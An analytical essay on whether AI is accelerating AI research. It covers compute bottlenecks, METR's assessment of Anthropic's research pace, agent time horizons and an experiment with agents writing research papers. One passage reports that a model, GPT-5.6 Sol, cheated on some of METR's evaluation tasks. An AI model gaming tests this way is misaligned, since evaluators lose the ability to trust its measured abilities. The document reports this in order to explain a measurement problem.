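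Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas before a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as one of several inputs that could run short, along with human labour, the computing that runs AI researchers, and the computing that trains the final model. The last two use the same chips as experiments, so if a company has a fixed stock, each chip it uses to run AI researchers is one it can't use to test their ideas.

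Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using over 10% more computing per researcher, σ is above 1 and computing and researchers are substitutes. If they use less than 10% more, σ is below 1 and the two are complements. Clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments better if the two are substitutes, but if they are complements, adding researchers without adding computing soon stops producing more research.

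Yudkowsky's thought experiment about researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster shows how much depends on σ. They have ordinary computers, so an experiment that takes a day seems to them to last almost three years. They would have ample time to plan it and to study the last one, but they would still have to wait for the result. The standard formula for research effort, if labour *L* and experiment compute *K* both start at 1 and matter equally, is

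effort = (½·*K*^ρ + ½·*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(*K*·*L*). Raising *L* to 1,000 and leaving *K* at 1 gives the following results.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 0.89 | 15 times | About 270 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | No gain | No gain |

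If the weights in the formula can vary, Yudkowsky's two guesses (a fiftyfold gain from faster researchers and at most a fivefold gain from faster computers) together imply a σ of about 0.88, or less if the true factor for computers is below five. Although he is a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion, his guesses therefore make labour and computing slight complements, which means there is a ceiling. Taking both guesses at face value, that ceiling is about 4,000 times the original effort, so the limit guaranteed by a σ below 1 may be far too high to be reassuring.

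### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used more of it per employee. If each company was minimising its costs, the strength of that response gives σ. The estimate was 2.58, which would make computing and labour strong substitutes.

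Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest model, which take more computing as that model grows. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. When they counted these experiments instead of raw computing, σ came out at −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

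| Version of the estimate | σ, raw computing | σ, experiments near full size |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks. But a different way of pricing computing moves the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. (The margin of error includes 1.)

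If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is that the feedback strength *r* exceeds 1, as already described. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate without end only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

The data are too limited to choose between the two versions. The 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and the staff counts do not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Their data would not show a company moving chips from training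 to experiments.

Theoretical work does not fill the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but it leaves shortages of training and experiment compute to later studies.

### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

The two estimates differ over whether researchers must test ideas near full scale. If a test at one thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-scale result, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-scale test needs. Better judgement about which small results will carry over would then help as much as more chips.

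Dettmers's own career suggests that researchers can often manage with small experiments. For QLoRA, a method of adapting large models on modest hardware, he ran thousands of them to learn which variables mattered at larger scale. In 2024 he turned to agents that repair software, starting with a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. He improved its score more by carefully reading records of its attempts than by using computing power. He noticed that it kept miscopying function names. Matching the misspelled names to the nearest real ones raised its score from 0% to 7%, and other fixes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that GPT-4o achieved with similar tools at the time.

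He and an intern, Ethan Shen, later had 32 GPUs for a project that usually needs far more. They looked for exercises that needed little computing power and predicted SWE-bench scores. In the best one, a model had to find a function in the code from a summary of it, and the results matched SWE-bench scores almost perfectly. They also saved computing power by accepting training examples without running tests on them.

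This is good evidence that ingenuity can replace some experiment compute. However, the team generated its training examples with GLM 4.5-Air, a much larger model that another company had already trained. Small teams can refine abilities that large training runs produced, but their success doesn't show that anyone could have discovered those abilities on 32 GPUs.

### Memory, factories and electricity

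As a doctoral student, Dettmers argued on a forum, under the name tim_dettmers, that silicon could never match the density of computation that the brain achieves on about 20 watts. He also wrote that manufacturing faults made 3D memory almost uneconomic. Stacked memory has since become the most expensive component of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63% of component costs in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 13% for the logic circuits that calculate. Dettmers's claim that moving and storing data is the expensive part of computing has held up better than his doubts about 3D memory.

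Demand for memory has also outrun supply. Spending on components by the four largest designers of AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to high-bandwidth memory. Prices kept rising in 2026. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of capital spending to higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. The shortage makes new chips more expensive, which slows expansion, but a company can keep improving its software while it waits for them.

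Epoch AI expects factories for the most advanced chips to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as Rubin and its rivals compete for the same production lines. New factories take years to build, so this limit is also slow to ease.

Electricity limits how large a site can be more than it limits research at a site already running. If each Grace Blackwell chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking (a rough assumption), the 100,000 chips behind Astra draw about 200 megawatts, as much as ten million human brains. The 400,000 chips that Huang says will follow would need about 800 megawatts. As Dettmers says, the gap in energy efficiency between silicon and the brain is enormous, but it raises the cost of machine intelligence without making it impossible.

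Replacing old chips also gets more computing from the same power supply. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the energy efficiency of the best chips had doubled about every two years. According to CoreWeave's figures, Rubin produces about twice as much text per megawatt as the GB300 at ordinary speeds.

New sites also face political limits. On 1 November 2026 SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip-industry research firm, judged the data centres planned for 2027 largely secure. It was less sure about 2028, and called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to American construction. This fits Dettmers's two-year estimate quite well, although the obstacle would be local opposition rather than the physics of computing.

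These shortages matter more if the self-improvement loop is slow. In the growth model's example with *r* at 1.4 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 4.8 years, long enough for memory prices, factories and permits to affect it. If the first doubling took one month, the same gain would take less than five months. A permit freeze in Texas could hardly affect it, and experiment compute would be the only one of these limits that could take effect in time.

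### Getting more from the same chips

Developers can lower the cost of a given AI ability without new chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what customers pay to reach a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For leading models, that price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Unlike most estimates of *r*, these prices measure the cost of running a model.

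Better hardware explains only part of the fall. If chips improved by 49% a year, other causes, including better software and thinner profit margins, explain the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7. Even if margins account for much of that factor, the rest is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's view that little remains to improve in how models run.

AI has already contributed to such gains, though the clearest early example was small. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements cut the training time of large language models by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive gains of that size.

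As with the estimates of *r*, growing experiment compute may explain part of this record. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Efficiency gains made existing abilities cheaper, but new abilities still tended to need more computing power. A company could therefore run several times as many copies of last year's AI researcher on the same chips, but might still have to wait for new chips to get a better one.

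## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Researchers outside the AI companies have had to use public benchmark scores and survey answers to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, examine its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff used AI. But Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version.

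### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

The newsletter writer Zvi reproduces METR's list of the information it saw about Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. It also includes the number of employees, who contributed to which advances, how much code employees merged, how much they spent on AI agents, and their internal survey responses. About 15 employees gave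 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It cut estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose only that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

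Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and said the details were commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be sincere, though the first also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position under its own safety policy.

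Brinsa objects to the timing of disclosure as much as to the secrecy. If a model helps to build its successor, outsiders could have used the months between an internal advance and its disclosure to act on it.

METR also depended on Anthropic to some extent. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the removals. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety research and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

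### The index and its margins of error

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and their difficulty. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's comparison that Anthropic advanced as much in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

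The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The difficulty assumption matters more as benchmarks saturate, meaning that models solve nearly all the tasks. Suppose one model solves 95 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 99. The successor is slightly better if the four additional tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but far better if they are enormously harder. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

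| Measurement | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Bot Mutiny reports the figure for all developers and METR's two explanations of why it is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would have raised the combined scores in earlier years and made the recent acceleration look smaller.

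A slow baseline would exaggerate the acceleration, as understated early scores would. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and gave reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If Anthropic was then progressing at three quarters of its normal pace, a pace 1.9 times the baseline would be only about 1.4 times normal.

METR's headline figure also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a stated goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade, so METR thinks the index may overstate broader progress. But it also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. These errors could partly cancel out, but by an unknown amount.

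The team disagreed, but most members settled on a doubling, even though METR had thought any marked acceleration would be surprising. It reasoned that returns to research diminish and that progress depends on growth in computing, so a faster pace would require a remarkable increase in some other input. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

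### Why public models can look on trend

METR has added unreleased models to its data, and they continue to rise above the old trend. Zvi thinks that before this, one could reasonably argue from released models alone that little had changed, with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026 and roughly the old rate of progress before and after it.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. For Model 2, this dates the advance months earlier than a public launch would.

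A growing delay between training and release can completely hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's index score rises by one point a month until October 2025 and by two points a month afterwards. By October 2026, its best internal model has gained 24 points. If the company released its models immediately in October 2025 but holds them back for six months by October 2026, its best public model dates from April 2026 and has gained 12 points in 12 months, the same as the old pace. If the delay were constant, outsiders would still see the acceleration, but later.

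Anthropic's own estimates followed this pattern. According to Zvi, the company estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's tests and risks, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, an outside assessor, explained its higher figure of 1.9 by saying it had included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

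Including the newer models also helps distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. If a company makes one unusually large model, its scores jump once and then rise at the old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility for Mythos Preview, because leaked information described the model as part of a new, larger tier. METR's finding about computing, described below, is evidence against that explanation for the acceleration as a whole, and the models that followed Mythos made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

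The same analysis suggested that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on its own index. METR's second explanation of the 1.4 figure assumes instead that Anthropic tunes to benchmarks less than others do. An outsider with access to the test problems could settle this by scoring the unreleased models on new problems.

Some acceleration was visible without internal data. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. Those models first appeared in late 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so they don't obviously explain a further acceleration from October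 2025.

Companies' combined growth rate can also rise when no single company's does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic's share of it had grown. METR avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

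### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can progress faster because it buys more chips, hires more people, finds a good idea or gets more help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training compute may well have kept growing, but no faster than before.

The remaining causes are harder to separate. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. By October 2026 it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about 20%.

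METR called the 80% a guess with substantial uncertainty, and there is reason for that caution. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, and that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The effects of hiring and AI are also hard to separate in the records, because a new employee who directs several AI agents adds to both.

The researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. One told METR that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because programming each one would have taken a day or two, and that with AI they now try far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Some staff described early signs that this was changing.

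METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no significant evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This matters for the dispute over whether clever researchers can make up for scarce chips, because Whitfill and Wu had to guess at experiment compute for lack of direct figures. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail and was not confident in its final view, and Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. The finding also covers only whether progress will continue, not whether it will keep accelerating. METR saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate, partly because it had seen no strong diminishing returns, but added that it might be missing important bottlenecks.

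### What staff report about their own productivity

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people had voted quickly with emoji reactions, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much.

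Such figures are hard to interpret partly because a speed-up can be defined in different ways. In May, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of people who use AI at work. An engineer might use AI to draw ten charts in an hour that would have taken her ten hours by hand. She worked ten times as fast, but if she thought the charts were worth no more than an hour of her time, she gained nothing. People are drawn to tasks that AI does quickly, so their reported speed can rise much more than the value of their work. Speed measures can also miss gains, for instance when AI helps somebody take on more valuable work.

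Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one where technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The writer considered this very unlikely and would have expected much faster AI progress overall if it were true.

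Measured gains have been far smaller than reported ones, though the measurements are older. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. In a February update (METR 2026), developers returning from the first study finished 18% sooner with AI (interval from 38% sooner to 9% later), and newly recruited developers finished 4% sooner (interval from 15% sooner to 9% later). Both intervals include zero. METR thought the real gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks that had dropped out of the sample. Such dropout is one reason these experiments are becoming harder to run.

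Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated in July that, if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's output would more than double under every economic model it tried. In one standard model, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding would become 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive.

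Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Even if researchers really are 2.8 times as productive, the company's research does not move 2.8 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power.

### The companies' measures of AI-led research

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year.

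The rise is striking but a weak basis for extrapolation, because it covers only about six months and the company both chose the scale and supplied the judges. AI is also likely to take over the easiest work first, as Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking comparison suggests, so the step from 26% to 60% may be harder than the step from 1% to 26%. Nor does AI's share of the work measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects and people spend the time they save checking its results, progress might not accelerate at all.

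Tom's Hardware lists several other Anthropic figures on what the models can do, but warns that all are self-reported and unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Besides Claude's share of the merged code (more than 80%), they include its success rate on the hardest and least well-specified coding tasks, which reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold one in April 2026.

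METR worries that its finding holds only for well-specified tasks, but the 76% figure suggests that AI has also improved quickly on vaguer ones, at least in programming. The 52-fold figure means much less than it seems to, because it applies to one test program with an exact measure of success, and a training run would hardly become cheaper if that step was already a small part of its cost.

OpenAI makes a similar claim. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI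 hopes to have an AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028. No outside group has published an assessment of OpenAI's research speed comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing or other inputs.

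Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

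In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

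In its share sale filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. Her reading is plausible, and METR's estimates are close enough to two that a cautious company would act as if she were right. But the estimates don't prove that she is. The policy refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. The policy also compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR suspects its own baseline was slow.

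The published figures also use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while Anthropic's Risk Report compared it with what the pace would be today without AI. If research gets harder every year, the second comparison would give the larger number, because progress without AI would now be slower than it used to be. Extra staff would have the opposite effect, because they raise today's pace with or without AI.

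### What a doubled pace does to the situated argument

Sceptics can no longer claim that AI does not speed up AI research at all. METR would not have been surprised by a pace as low as 1.3 times the old one, but even that is a noticeable acceleration, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Only the lowest of its alternative analyses, which gives 1.1, comes close to no change.

The result also counts against Chollet's claim that human brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. If progress doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, and the main change was cheap artificial labour, then a shortage of labour had been holding the research back. The interviews suggest that this was mainly a shortage of programming time rather than insight, since researchers had more ideas than they could implement. Chollet could fairly reply that AI achieved this inside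 an organisation with its own chips, data and experienced staff, which is how he expects artificial minds to contribute.

His bottleneck argument is stronger, and a very large speed-up on the work AI helps with, though it sounds the most alarming, would support it most. Suppose AI makes that work *g* times as fast and leaves a share *s* of the old research time unchanged. Research as a whole then runs 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*g*) times as fast, which stays below 1/*s* however large *g* becomes. If the overall factor is 2, a larger *g* implies a larger *s*, and so a lower limit on any speed-up.

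| Real gain on the work AI helps with, *g* | Share of time AI leaves unchanged, *s* | Limit on overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 6 times | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 4 times | 33% | 3 times |
| 2.5 times | 17% | 6 times |
| 2 times | 0% | None |

If Anthropic's staff are 12 times as productive, nearly half of the old research time went on work that AI has not touched, and the company is already close to the most it can gain without changing that work. If the polls are greatly exaggerated and the true gain is nearer 2.5 times, the present doubling leaves much more room for improvement. The case for an intelligence explosion is therefore stronger if METR was right to distrust the polls. The table assumes that *s* stays fixed, but early signs of AI doing research on its own suggest that it may shrink.

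Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Zvi similarly concludes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, while granting that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could intervene. Both conclusions depend on the doubling being the first of several, but METR measured only one change of pace. That doubling could come from a feedback loop strong enough to run away, or from one with half the strength needed to sustain itself, which would eventually settle at exactly twice the old pace.

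A second assessment a year later could help tell these cases apart. If Anthropic were still advancing at about twice its 2024–2025 pace, the loop would seem to have settled. If it were advancing at four times that 2024–2025 pace, with no faster growth in staff or computing, sceptics would find it hard to argue that the bottlenecks were close.

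## What AI research agents still need from people

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate doesn't show which parts of the research still depend on people. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps, can read papers, write code and start experiments entirely on a computer. If the situated view is right, agents should do well at this work until it depends on human judgement, outside feedback or results that arrive slowly.

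### Time horizons

METR measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time.

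Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent values from METR's data file, read on 6 October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
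| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The margins of error are wide, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, so the Mythos figure means little more than "at least 16 hours". METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within months the new set also had too few long tasks to measure the models reliably.

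Cheating has made the measurements even harder. In June METR could not settle on a 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The data file has no horizons for any newer leading model, so the last usable values date from spring 2026.

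METR has found that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at similar rates, so the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a roughly constant delay. Metavert gives the current doubling time as about 129 days. At that rate, the ratios in the table mean that models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length nine to fourteen months after they reach 50%. A contributor to the forum discussion *METR Time Horizons* noticed the two measures diverging and passed on a friend's suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is far above the others, which fits that explanation.

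Retrying until a check confirmed success would only partly make up for an agent's low reliability. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. Even with a perfect check and unlimited attempts, it could therefore have solved only about two thirds of them. It needed a better idea or someone's help to solve the rest.

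METR designs its tasks to be well-specified and self-contained, which is fair to the people it hires, who come to each task without background. A two-hour task is therefore one a new employee could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Their scores also drop substantially when METR judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench.

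Time horizons also vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to work such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR reports similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't show that an agent has a 12-hour horizon in choosing research directions.

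### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had no automatic score. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. One question was whether developers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when new data make a model for analysing tables less accurate.

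Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, paid access to GPUs, the open web, and the ability to start helper agents. The experimenters fixed a software fault, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice on the research.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both authors thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they gave one paper a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject) on the conference's six-point scale, criticising the choice of data and experiments, the obscure writing and the lack of a new contribution.

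The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches to the alarm, dismissed them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could use the model's inner workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Neither agent started again, although each had used less than half of its model budget by the end.

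To check whether the harness had caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. That agent found better data but made most of them again, and it used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

They also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the original harness after reading the logs of earlier failures. In this small exercise in AI improving AI, the model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems. However, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to help with frontier AI research, so the result may understate what an unrestricted model could do.

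Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias, but the team released the reviews and logs for others to check. The experiment is good evidence that these agents could not do this kind of research unaided in mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, or about AI research made up of smaller steps.

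Other agents have done better with conference reviewers. In 2025, a leading language-research conference accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from Intology, though people had helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues, who mention the case, distrust this kind of evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

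### Whether machines can judge research

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents plenty of criticism. A helper agent reviewed their drafts, and three outside AI tools could also assess them. The helper never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections human experts later made, but it listed the most serious ones alongside trivial ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

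If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a developer could use their verdicts as a training signal, as AlphaGo Zero used the results of its games. Agents might then learn the judgement they lacked. The experiment can't show whether the reviewers can tell the difference, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

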